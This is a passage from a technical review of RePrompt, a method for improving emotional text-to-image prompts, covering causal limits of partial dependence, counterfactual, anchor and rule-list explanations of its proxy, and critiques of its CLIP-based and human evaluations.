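The other features must also account for every common cause of the studied feature and the outcome. The subject of a text can be such a cause, as in the earlier example of party descriptions with many nouns and low scores. RePrompt has no feature for the subject or the emotion, although EmpatheticDialogues labels every text with an emotion. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) argue in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that the problem is general. Existing causal explanations of models use raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the inputs and the model's output. Readable summaries of the input, such as word counts, are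 more useful for working out how to change the model's behaviour, but this assumption fails for them.

Finally, the studied feature must not affect any of the others. RePrompt's features break this condition by construction, because adding an adjective changes the mean concreteness of the adjectives. If a user adds "loving" (1.73) to the acrobat prompt, the number of adjectives rises from two to three and their mean concreteness falls from 4.56 to 3.62. The curve for the number of adjectives keeps the mean at 4.56, so at best it shows the effect of adding an adjective whose concreteness equals that mean.

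Holding other features fixed can reverse a conclusion. In Zhao and Hastie's analysis of the Boston housing data, homes further from the centres of employment cost more on average. With crime, pollution and other features held fixed, the predicted price fell with distance, mostly within the first stretch from the centre. The first result describes the total effect of distance, including everything that changes along with it, and the second leaves out the effects of the features held fixed. Someone who adds words to a prompt gets the total effect of adding them, including any changes to the prompt's other features.

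Zhao also lists consistency among the assumptions, which here means that setting a feature to a value must mean making one definite change. "Five nouns" fails this requirement, because adding "rain, letter, suitcase" and adding "balloons, cake, confetti" both produce it. At most, a curve can estimate an average over the words people tend to use, so a user who picks unusual words may get a different result.

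ALE plots need such assumptions too. Zhao shows that the plots estimate a feature's direct effect, which leaves out changes that pass through the other features. This interpretation requires that nothing else influences both the studied feature and the others. A prompt's subject probably influences nearly all its word counts, so this assumption is doubtful.

One of Zhao and Hastie's examples comes close to meeting the conditions with a feature much like RePrompt's. They used 39,797 online news articles to study whether the number of keywords affects how often people share an article. Editors usually choose the keywords near the end of the process, so it was plausible that the article's other properties could affect the number of keywords but not be affected by it. Articles with more keywords got more shares, but the partial dependence curve suggested a much smaller effect that appeared only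 below four keywords. The closest equivalent for images is a style phrase that a user adds to a finished description. No similar argument applies to nouns and verbs, because they are part of the description from the start.

Zhao and Hastie recommend using these plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing those in a designed study. Such a study is much easier to run with an image generator than with house prices. To test the rule about nouns, researchers could take 1,600 texts with more than three nouns, generate one image from each original and one from a version with fewer nouns, and compare the scores. If the starting noise accounts for half of the variance in scores and the edit has a similar effect on every text, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.025 standard deviations, small enough to detect an average effect of 0.1. The test would use 3,200 images,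 compared with the 10,000 that RePrompt used to train its proxy.

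## Counterfactual and rule-based explanations of the proxy

A partial dependence curve averages over every prompt, so it can't show what to change in one prompt. Wang and colleagues mention two other methods that could explain a proxy, Anchors and scalable Bayesian rule lists, but didn't test either. They use "counterfactual" loosely to cover both methods and partial dependence. A counterfactual explanation normally means the smallest change to one input that would change its prediction. An anchor is nearly the opposite, a condition that keeps the prediction the same when the other features change. A Bayesian rule list is itself a model, simple enough to read without a separate explanation.

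### The smallest change to one prompt

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns what would have to change without having to understand the model. For an input *x*, they look for a new input *x*′ that solves

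min over *x*′, max over λ: λ · (*g*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the target prediction, *d* is the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much it matters to hit the target. In practice, one solves for *x*′, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to *y*′. As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

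MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the median distance between the prompts' values for that feature and the feature's median. Dividing by it makes changes count for less in features that vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to follow.

In the two-feature proxy from the last section, cutting prompt C from five nouns to three raises its prediction from 0.4 to 0.5. Adding a second adjective raises the prediction further, but only after that cut. Across the four example prompts, the median absolute deviation is 1.5 for nouns and 1 for adjectives. The counterfactual for a target of 0.5 is therefore the cut alone, at a distance of 2/1.5 = 1.33. For a target of 0.6, the counterfactual also includes the second adjective, at a distance of 2/1.5 + 1/1 = 2.33.

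The counterfactual for 0.5 doesn't change the adjectives, although they matter once the number of nouns is down to three. Wachter and colleagues warn, in their discussion of discrimination, that a counterfactual leaving a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

The squared term in the objective also penalizes predictions above the target, which makes little sense for a quality score. Prompt D has six nouns and three adjectives. Cutting the nouns to three raises its prediction from 0.4 to 0.6, at a distance of 2. A search for exactly 0.5 would also remove two adjectives, giving a lower prediction at a distance of 4. For prompts, a better search looks for the closest *x*′ with a prediction of at least 0.5.

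The search also needs limits on the values it can try. Wachter and colleagues show this with a model that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, coded as 0 or 1. An unconstrained search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once for each allowed value and keeping the closer answer. With an unscaled distance, the search also proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student. For prompts, the number of nouns must be a whole number, and mean concreteness must be between 1 and 5, or blank if there are no words to average. If emotion is a feature, it has to stay fixed, because someone who wants a picture of a lonely evening doesn't want a cheerful one.

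Wachter and colleagues use gradients to search for counterfactuals, but gradients don't help with decision trees, whose predictions stay constant between sudden jumps. RePrompt has six editable features, so one could instead divide each into ten levels and test every combination. That gives a million combinations, which the proxy can score in minutes.

An exhaustive search also makes it easy to collect several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, since the closest counterfactual may change something the person can't alter. They produce this set by starting the search from different random points. A user who needs all five nouns could then choose a counterfactual that changes the verbs or adjectives instead, if one exists for the proxy.

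### Turning a feature change into words

The instruction "two fewer nouns" is as vague as "five nouns". Suppose prompt C is "A lonely man waits at a station with a suitcase, a coat and a letter." There are ten ways to remove two of its five nouns. Removing "suitcase" and "coat" keeps the man and his letter, but removing "man" and "letter" leaves "lonely" with nothing to describe, and the picture may lose its only person. The two-feature proxy predicts the same score for all ten versions. RePrompt's proxy would score them differently mainly because of the mean concreteness of the remaining nouns.

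An edit can also transform the picture while barely changing the features. Replacing "lonely" with "cheerful", for example, leaves the number of adjectives the same. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives an example from text-prompted photo editing, where using the word "old" to age a man gave him glasses in one case but not in another, depending on the prompt that described the original photograph. A counterfactual in feature values therefore corresponds to a set of possible rewrites.

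As with partial dependence, the analyst can edit the text itself instead. A person or a language model writes a few dozen edits of prompt C, and the analyst runs the proxy on each and picks the smallest edit with a good enough prediction. *CELL your Model* (2024) looks for minimal, realistic edits of this kind that change some quality of a language model's output, such as its fairness. The proxy gives the same prediction for two edits with the same features, so choosing between them requires a person or some generated images.

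### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that applies to an input and is nearly sufficient for its predicted label. For a rule *A*, an input *x* and a random variant *z*, with *f* for the predicted label, the two important quantities are

precision(*A*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) given that *A* applies to *z* )

coverage(*A*) = P( *A* applies to *z* )

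For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues create variants by fixing the features in the rule and taking the others from a randomly chosen row. In their experiments, they counted a rule as an anchor only if its precision was at least 0.95, and they preferred the anchor with the highest coverage.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. Measuring every candidate's precision exactly would take too many predictions, so the algorithm estimates it from samples. It keeps sampling from the leading candidate and its strongest alternative until one is clearly better or the difference is too small to matter. It also keeps the ten best rules at each length, so one bad early choice doesn't determine the final rule.

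Take prompt B from the small example, with three nouns, two adjectives and a prediction of 0.6, and count predictions above 0.5 as "high".

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Fewer than 4 nouns | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least 2 adjectives | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fewer than 4 nouns and at least 2 adjectives | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Only the combined rule is an anchor. Prompt C, whose prediction is low, has two equally good anchors: "at least 4 nouns" and "fewer than 2 adjectives". Each guarantees a low prediction and covers half of the prompts. If the algorithm returned the rule about nouns, the user might cut C to three nouns and still get a low prediction, because C has only one adjective. An anchor's conditions are enough to keep a prediction, but breaking them may not change it.

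The main advantage of anchors is that people can tell when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to guess a model's predictions, but only when they felt very confident. For a model that predicted incomes, students who saw one anchor were right every time they guessed. Students who saw one linear explanation, which gives each feature a weight, were right 68% of the time. But the anchor group guessed in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the other group. After a second explanation, both groups were right nearly 90% of the time.

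A single anchor usually applies to a small share of cases. For boosted trees, the kind of model RePrompt's proxy uses, the average anchor applied to 5% to 28% of new cases, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the 5% average, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the cases, so a set of anchors can describe a good part of a model's behavior.

Anchors can also consist of words instead of feature values. Ribeiro and colleagues then keep the words in the rule and replace the others with similar words of the same part of speech. This would explain RePrompt's proxy poorly, because the replacements leave every word count unchanged. Sampling from the feature table avoids that problem but can produce impossible prompts, as partial dependence does. The Alan Turing Institute adds that anchors require cutting continuous features into intervals, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

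### Bayesian rule lists

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies to a case decides its prediction. The small proxy takes three lines:

1. If the prompt has at least 4 nouns, the chance of a high score is 0.4.
2. Otherwise, if it has at least 2 adjectives, the chance is 0.6.
3. Otherwise, the chance is 0.5.

These lines give exactly the same predictions as the original formula, including its interaction term. Their order matters because the line about adjectives applies only to prompts with fewer than four nouns. Someone who read that line alone would expect 0.6 for prompt D, but the full list predicts 0.4.

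Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, fit such lists to data in two stages. They first collect conditions that hold for a reasonable share of the cases, such as "at least 4 nouns". In their experiments this gave about 300 candidates, mostly with one or two conditions each. They then search for the list with the highest posterior probability, which is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. The prior favours lists near a length that the user chooses, with a small number of conditions per rule. With their usual settings, each line contributes this factor to the likelihood:

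*N*₀! · *N*₁! / (*N*₀ + *N*₁ + 1)!

*N*₀ and *N*₁ are the numbers of low and high cases that the line captures, excluding any that an earlier line captured. A line with nine high cases and one low case contributes 1/110, while a line with five of each contributes 1/2772. The likelihood is therefore higher for lists whose lines separate high cases from low ones.

The search moves between lists by adding, removing or swapping rules at random, favoring better lists. Yang and colleagues ran 20 searches of 5,000 steps each. Finally, each line gets the probability (*N*₁ + 1) / (*N*₀ + *N*₁ + 2). If 400 of the 1,000 texts with at least four nouns had high scores, the first line's probability would be 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.015.

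A rule list could replace RePrompt's LightGBM proxy. Fitting a list to the same features and high/low labels and comparing AUCs on the same five folds would test this. If the list also reached about 0.60, the trees would be unnecessary, and the explanation would lose no detail because the list would be both the model and the explanation. Yang and colleagues found that their rule list predicted only slightly worse than several opaque models on a dataset of 45,121 people's incomes.

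A list might well match the trees here, because the features explain so little of the score that a complex model has little to gain. The list would do worse if the score depended on many small effects that add up. Six features that each add a different small amount above some threshold can produce 64 different predictions, so an exact list would need 64 lines.

If the list does predict worse, one could still fit it to the trees' predictions and use it to summarize them, though this adds another approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues object to simple imitations of a whole model because users can't tell where the imitation is wrong.

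### What happens when the proxy is weak

The methods answer different questions, and refitting the proxy on new texts affects each in its own way.

| Method | Question | What a refit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction vary with one feature? | The curve's height and cut-offs |
| Counterfactual | What is the least change that raises this prompt's prediction? | Which feature to change, and by how much |
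| Anchor | Which conditions are enough to keep this prediction? | Which of several rules appears, and how long it is |
| Rule list | What is the prediction for each group of prompts? | The rules and their order |

RePrompt's proxy for image-emotion alignment has an AUC of 0.60. If its probabilities are accurate, this means that about two thirds of the texts have a predicted chance of high alignment between 0.41 and 0.59, and very small changes would turn many predictions from low to high. A counterfactual for this proxy should therefore aim for a minimum gain in that chance, such as 0.1, instead of a change of label.

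Anchors work poorly for predictions near the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose predicted chance of a high income was 0.57, a value that would be ordinary for RePrompt's proxy. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, education, occupation and country, so it would apply to hardly anyone else.

An anchor's precision is also easy to misread because it measures agreement with the proxy's label, not with the scores of real images. Prompt B's anchor has a precision of 1, yet the proxy gives such prompts only a 60% chance of an above-average image. Anyone who publishes anchors for a weak proxy should also report how often the matching prompts actually scored high.

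A counterfactual search looks for high predictions, so it tends to find texts for which the proxy predicts too high. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same technique produces adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real ones. A counterfactual may depend on the proxy's error for a single text, whereas a partial dependence curve averages such errors over thousands. One safeguard is to refit the proxy 15 times, as Molnar and colleagues do for their error bands, and keep only changes that raise the prediction in nearly every refit.

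Rule lists fitted to different samples can differ greatly yet predict equally well. Yang and colleagues fitted lists to finished games of tic-tac-toe to predict whether X had won. The list from one fold contained the ways X can get three in a row, the list from another contained the ways O can, and both predicted the winner almost perfectly. On data about a telephone company's customers, the lists also differed between folds but reused similar rules. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), which introduced Bayesian rule lists, treats the large number of good lists as an advantage because users can pick the one they like. For explaining a generator it is more of a drawback, since a feature may be missing from the list only because another took its place. The algorithm in Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for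 Categorical Data*, finds the best list for a dataset and certifies that it is optimal, so the result doesn't depend on chance in the search, though it can still change with the sample.

A rule list has an advantage when the proxy is weak, because it prints a probability with each rule. If all the probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the reader can see how little the features matter.

None of these methods can correct for a missing feature. In the earlier example of party descriptions, all three would point to the nouns instead of the subject. Separating the effects of the two requires editing the prompts and generating images from the edited versions.

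### Edited prompts and learned rules on image generators

Several recent projects edit prompts and generate the resulting images. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) treats a generator and the model that scores its output as one system that takes a prompt and returns a score. The definition of a counterfactual then still applies, but because the same prompt can produce different scores, the explanation has to concern the probability of a result.

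Studies of bias use "counterfactual prompts" in another sense. *BiasConnect* (2025) and *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) vary something chosen in advance, such as the gender of the person in the prompt, and use a vision-language model to check which other attributes of the people in the images also change. Wachter and colleagues instead start from a desired output and search for an edit that produces it.

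Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, learned general rules from edits. They started from 150 image captions and had a language model add, remove or replace one concept at a time to make the image match its prompt less well. The edits keep the sentence grammatical, so replacing the man in "a man and his son" with a woman also changes "his" to "her". They generated three images per prompt, scored how well each matched the prompt, and kept the lowest score. A language model then summarized which kinds of edit worked and which didn't in a list of strategies, which the researchers call a constitution, and revised the list over several rounds.

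Generating new images in every round would have been too expensive, so Kalibhat and colleagues used a surrogate, a language model that receives the constitution and a proposed edit and predicts whether the edit will succeed. As the constitution improved, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 80–82% to 91–92% for the generators Imagen 4, DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.

This design avoids two of RePrompt's problems, because the surrogate receives the full text and the data record what happened when the same prompt changed. But the surrogate is opaque. It was already about 80% accurate with the first draft of the constitution, and some of that accuracy may come from the language model's general knowledge rather than the written rules. Running it without a constitution would show how much the rules contribute.

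The rules differed between generators. GPT-Image 1 did worse when an edit removed the object of a verb or an important relation between things. Imagen 4 did worse when an edit added prominent unrelated objects or a conflicting setting. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the scoring model is reliable, so some rules may describe its mistakes instead of the generator's. Because they keep the lowest of three scores, a rule may also identify edits that make good images less consistent, not edits that make the typical image worse.

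In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest descriptions that a generator can't draw correctly. They combined 758 things, such as "dog" or "table", with up to two of 437 attributes and generated 25 images for each combination they tested. A vision-language model picked the best description of each image from several options, and a combination counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its choices were right. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 things even without attributes, and the search found 247,430 failures in total for this model. A newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, often drew a pink tomato as red, although it could draw a purple one.

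When a combination fails, the search skips every longer combination that contains it, because extra attributes should only make the task harder. In effect, Chen and colleagues treat the failed combination as an anchor for failure, but they don't sample the longer prompts to measure its precision. They mention that "a red strawberry" can be easier to draw than "a strawberry", but consider such exceptions rare.

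Chen and colleagues also use a proxy, a small network that predicts each combination's success rate from text embeddings. It directs the search towards likely failures, so the search finds them roughly twice as fast. This use of a proxy is much safer than RePrompt's because the network's errors only waste search time, and every reported failure still comes from images the model actually generated. The search requires a lot of images, about 11 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

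The scoring model is a bigger concern. Its scores matched people's judgments on 96% of the things but only about 85% of the attributes, which is close to the 80% threshold for failure. The share of combinations that failed rose from 21% without attributes to 84% with one, and some of that increase may come from scoring errors.

*FineGRAIN* (2025) starts from users' complaints instead. Its researchers sorted the complaints into 27 types of failure and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each by hand. People can take in 27 types much more easily than 247,430 combinations, but the list can include only failures that somebody has already noticed. A rule list fitted to Chen and colleagues' results might reduce the failures to a page of rules that nobody had to think of beforehand. Its features could be the 29 subcategories of their attributes, such as material, style and weather.

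## Turning the curves into prompt edits and testing them

Wang and colleagues turned the ranges from their partial dependence curves into three editing rules, their rubric, and automated the editing.

| Part of speech | When the rule applies | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | More than 3 | Remove the least salient until 3 are left |
| Verbs | More than 2 | Remove the least salient until 2 are left |
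| Adjectives | Fewer than 2, or mean concreteness below 2.0 | Add 3 related adjectives with concreteness above 2.0 |

(The printed verb rule tells the reader to remove nouns until two verbs are left, evidently a slip.) The algorithm chooses which words to remove and add by their saliency. For a word *w* in a text *T*, this is the CLIP score between the word and the whole text with the emotion's name added at the end:

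saliency(*w*) = cos( CLIP(*w*), CLIP(*T* + emotion) )

The editing then takes five steps:

1. Label each word's part of speech and drop everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives.
2. Compute the saliency of each remaining word.
3. Remove the least salient nouns and verbs until the text is within the limits.
4. If the text needs adjectives, look up words related to its three most salient words in ConceptNet. Keep the adjectives with concreteness above 2.0 and add the three most salient.
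5. Add the emotion's name and join everything with commas.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on the text "My best friend will be going to school in another country for 4 years", with the emotion "sad". The text has four nouns, so the algorithm removes the least salient one, "years". The text has only one adjective, "best", so the algorithm looks up words related to "friend", "going" and "school" and adds "current", "cold" and "advance". The new prompt is "best, friend, going, school, country, current, cold, advance, sad".

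"Cold" may well make the picture sadder, but the prompt no longer has "another" or "4 years", so nothing in it indicates that the friend is moving abroad or for how long. The three added words can also be nouns, and a list has no grammar to show whether they are. If the generator treats them as nouns, the prompt has six nouns, twice the rubric's limit.

The rubric is also only loosely based on the curves. The curve for adjectives supports having at least two, but the decision to add three came from a separate trial of adding one to five, in which adding more than three brought no benefit. Adding three adjectives also doesn't guarantee the recommended mean concreteness of 2.0. If a text has two adjectives rated 1.5 and the algorithm adds three rated 2.1, the mean is only 1.86. The algorithm doesn't run the edited prompt through the proxy, which would show in milliseconds whether the prediction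 had improved.

### Results with CLIP scores

For the tests, Wang and colleagues used 146 of the 200 texts from their interview study, covering eight of the original ten emotions. They dropped "anxious" because DALL-E 2's content policy blocked many of the words, and removed 14 texts about fear, loneliness or sadness that contained words like "die". The unpleasant texts in the test are therefore fairly mild.

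DALL-E 2 generated images from four versions of each text: the original, an interview participant's manual edit, the original with the emotion's name added, and RePrompt's edit. RePrompt also adds the emotion's name, so without the third version as a control, a gain from that one word could be mistaken for a gain from the rubric.

All three edited versions had higher CLIP scores for image-emotion alignment than the original, and RePrompt's were the highest. The manual edits scored lower than simply adding the emotion's name, but this comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who wrote them. The score measures how close an image is to the emotion's name, which the other two edits always included in the prompt. A person might instead have conveyed loneliness by describing a dark, quiet street.

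RePrompt's edits and the manual edits scored lower than the original text on image-text alignment, as expected, since both change or remove parts of that text. Adding only the emotion's name raised the score.

Wang and colleagues also tried the rubric on 1,200 texts from Twitter, using VQGAN-CLIP, which had generated the proxy's training data. RePrompt's images again had higher emotion scores than images from the original texts or from the texts with the emotion's name added. So the gain in CLIP score isn't limited to one collection of texts, though nobody rated these images.

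### Results with human raters

Of 721 workers who responded on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 197 passed a short test of English and emotional understanding and completed the study. Each judged 15 groups of four images, one image per version of the text. This gave 2,955 judgements of the 146 groups, or about 20 per group. For each group, the raters ranked the images by how well they expressed the emotion, then rated each from 0 to 100. They then did the same for how well the images matched the text.

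The table compares each edited version with the original.

| Version | Emotion, CLIP score | Emotion, human rating | Text, CLIP score | Text, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion's name added | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Manual edit | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| RePrompt | Highest | Highest | Lower | Higher |

RePrompt's images expressed the emotion best according to both human ratings and CLIP scores, but Wang and colleagues call the practical differences in the ratings "very small". The human ratings and CLIP scores differed on how well the images matched the text. Perhaps people thought the edited prompts kept what mattered, or they let their first rating influence the second.

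When Wang and colleagues separated the emotions, RePrompt's advantage in the ratings held only for negative ones. They consider three explanations. People may notice differences between unpleasant images more readily, RePrompt may not have improved the pleasant ones enough, or CLIP may be poor at judging positive emotions. They think the second is less likely because CLIP scores showed no significant difference between positive and negative emotions. But this argument fails if the third explanation is right. CLIP scores barely track joy, so a higher score for a joyful text is hardly evidence of a more joyful picture. The third explanation would also make the second more likely, because the rubric came from a proxy fitted to CLIP scores and so was unlikely to capture what makes a picture look joyful.

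The rankings showed no significant differences between the four versions, even with the emotions separated. They also barely agreed with the ratings, although the same people had judged the same images moments earlier. The correlation was −0.11, whereas close agreement would give a strongly negative value because the best image has rank 1. Differences between raters and between texts would weaken the correlation, but they could only explain a value this low if differences within each group of four images made up about 1% of the variation in ratings. More likely, many people put little effort into dragging the images into order, or rated all four about the same. Careless rankings could hide a real difference, so these results neither support nor refute the ratings.

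The *p*-values, below 0.0001, also overstate the certainty. Wang and colleagues' statistical model accounts for differences between raters but not between texts or images. About 20 people rated each image, so if DALL-E 2 happened to produce a good one, all 20 ratings would tend to be high. If a fifth of the variance in ratings came from the particular image, the correct standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large as those that treat every rating as independent. The study is good evidence that people rated these particular images higher, but weaker evidence that the same would hold for new texts or images.

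### What the results show about the curves

RePrompt could improve the images even if its curves were wrong, because it makes five changes at once. It turns the sentence into a list, removes nouns, removes verbs, adds adjectives and adds the emotion's name. Only the changes to nouns, verbs and adjectives come from the curves, and Wang and colleagues didn't test any of them separately.

The comparison with the version that adds only the emotion's name rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that this word accounts for the whole gain. But it doesn't fully isolate the word's effect, because the prompts differ in length. In the example about the friend, "sad" would be one of 15 words if added to the original sentence, but it is one of nine in RePrompt's list. The emotion's name may have more influence in a shorter prompt, and if so, any way of shortening the text would help.

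Turning sentences into lists also takes the prompts far outside the proxy's training data. The proxy has features for other parts of speech, and dropping all the pronouns and prepositions sets their counts to zero, which rarely happens when people write about their day. A partial dependence curve for nouns holds these counts fixed, so it can't predict the result of changing them all together.

The list format may have done little harm with DALL-E 2, because the model seems to make poor use of the grammar that a list removes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that CLIP treats the objects and attributes in a text or image as an unordered collection, and DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP's vectors. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues also gave DALL-E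 2's image decoder the caption itself, hoping this would help it connect attributes to the right objects, but it made little difference.

### CLIP's overlapping roles

CLIP, in one version or another, has a part in nearly every stage of RePrompt:

| Stage | CLIP's role |
|---|---|
| Generating the training images | Guides VQGAN-CLIP towards the prompt |
| Scoring the training images | Provides the scores that the proxy learns |
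| Editing the prompts | Ranks the words to remove and add |
| Generating the test images | Provides the vectors from which DALL-E 2 makes an image |
| Scoring the test images | Measures alignment with the emotion and the text |

The first two roles create a problem for the curves. VQGAN-CLIP adjusts each image to bring its CLIP vector close to the prompt's. The emotion score compares the image's vector with the one for the emotion's name, so it may largely measure how close the prompt itself is to that name.

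This could produce the curve for nouns whatever the pictures look like. A short text about loneliness contains little else, so its vector may be close to the one for "lonely". Adding a bus, a phone and a sandwich to the text would move the vector away. Researchers could test this without images by computing the CLIP similarity between each of the 10,000 texts and its emotion's name, then fitting the same kind of proxy to those values. If the new curves were much the same as the original ones, the originals would mostly describe how CLIP represents text.

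RePrompt has an advantage in the computed test because CLIP helps select its words as well as generate and score the images. The algorithm selects adjectives that CLIP places near the text and its emotion. DALL-E 2 then draws two candidate CLIP vectors for each image and uses the one closer to the prompt's vector, and CLIP scores the result. The other three versions of a text also benefit from CLIP's part in generating and scoring the images, but their words were not selected with it.

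An earlier generator shows that using CLIP for both guidance and scoring can be misleading. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared guiding a diffusion model by CLIP with classifier-free guidance, which needs no second model. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more, but people preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and caption match. The 82-point gap in Elo ratings for caption match means that people would choose the classifier-free image about 62% of the time. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding images that the scoring model rated too highly. They had trained a separate CLIP model for guidance, so using different versions for guidance and scoring, as Wang and colleagues did, isn't enough to prevent the problem.

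Optimizing for CLIP can still produce images that people rate highly, though. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well images matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, while CLIP-guided GLIDE averaged 3.3, even with the best of five images selected for each prompt. However, the VQGAN-CLIP team had chosen the prompts, and the public GLIDE model was much smaller than the original.

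The human ratings are the best evidence that RePrompt does more than raise a CLIP score. The raters didn't use CLIP, and they preferred RePrompt's images to those made from the text with only the emotion's name added. Some part of the editing therefore probably helped with negative emotions, but the ratings can't show which part.

### The missing ablation

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method at a time to find out what each part contributes. An ablation of RePrompt should start with texts that have more than three nouns and fewer than two adjectives, so that both the noun rule and the adjective rule apply. Every version below includes the emotion's name.

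| Version of the text | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| 1. Original sentence | The starting point |
| 2. All its nouns, verbs and adjectives as a list | The change from sentence to list (against 1) |
| 3. The list with nouns and verbs trimmed | Trimming (against 2) |
| 4. The full list with three adjectives added | Adding adjectives (against 2) |
| 5. The trimmed list with three adjectives added | The full method, and any interaction |
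| 6. As 5, with words removed and added at random | Choosing words with CLIP (against 5) |
| 7. As 5, with adjectives below 2.0 in concreteness | The concreteness rule (against 5) |

In version 6, the random adjectives should come from the same ConceptNet lists and meet the same concreteness limit. If version 6 does as well as version 5, the word counts matter more than CLIP's choice of words. If version 2 does as well as version 5, the rubric adds no benefit beyond that of dropping the grammar.

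People should do the scoring, since CLIP chose some of the words. One group of raters should judge the emotion and another the match to the text, so that one judgment can't influence the other. With 1,600 texts and one image per version, the study needs 11,200 images, slightly more than RePrompt's training set. At the rate Wang and colleagues paid, one rating of each image would cost about $930. The standard error of a difference between two versions would be at most about 0.035 standard deviations of a single rating. Versions 2 to 5 give two comparisons for trimming and two for adding adjectives, which lowers this maximum to about 0.025.

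One image per text is enough here because the goal is an average over texts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, generated ten images for each of over 18,000 prompts because they wanted a reliable score for every prompt a participant wrote. An ablation would need several images per text only to find out which individual texts benefit from the edits.

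Even if trimming clearly helped, that would not confirm the curve's shape. To test the limit of three nouns, researchers would have to cut the same texts to five, four, three, two and one nouns, then compare the measured scores with the curve. They could also run the proxy on every edited text and check whether the texts with larger predicted gains also have larger measured gains. Wang and colleagues could have done this second check with the 146 texts and images they already had.

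Nobody can now repeat the original test through DALL-E 2's API. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* announced that it would shut down on May 12, 2026, and Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI removed it that day. VQGAN-CLIP is open source and would be better for testing the curves anyway, since the proxy learned from its images. A current generator would be better for testing whether the rules are still useful.

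### Editing prompts without an explanation

A newer, unrelated method, also called RePrompt, improves prompts without a proxy or a set of rules. Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason about a prompt in writing and produce a more detailed version. For "a photo of a couch below a vase", the model puts the vase on a shelf above the couch, which gives the generator a plausible way to draw the arrangement.

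The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. For each prompt, the language model writes four new versions, and the generator FLUX makes an image from each. The reward combines ImageReward, a preference model, with a vision-language model's judgement of quality and accuracy. It also includes a bonus or penalty for the format and for staying between 15 and 77 tokens. The algorithm then compares the four rewards:

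*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the values of *A* are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two versions more likely and the first two less likely. The comparison is always between versions of the same prompt, so a difficult topic can't make a particular kind of wording look bad. Wang and colleagues' proxy compared different texts, so it didn't rule this out.

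Reinforcement learning doesn't need many more images than RePrompt's proxy. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, with four versions of each and three passes through the data, for about 12,000 images, while the proxy needed 10,000. The proxy therefore saves few images if the only aim is better prompts, and its main advantage is that people can study it.

Wu and colleagues did test the parts of their method separately, using GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions.

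| Prompt given to FLUX | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 |
| Rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B without further training | 0.68 |
| After training on example rewrites only | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 0.72 |
| After both | 0.76 |

Prompts rewritten by the much larger GPT-5 scored 0.73. Reinforcement learning alone, without the written reasoning, scored 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the full method. About two thirds of the full method's gain came from prompts about position, where the score rose from 0.18 to 0.62.

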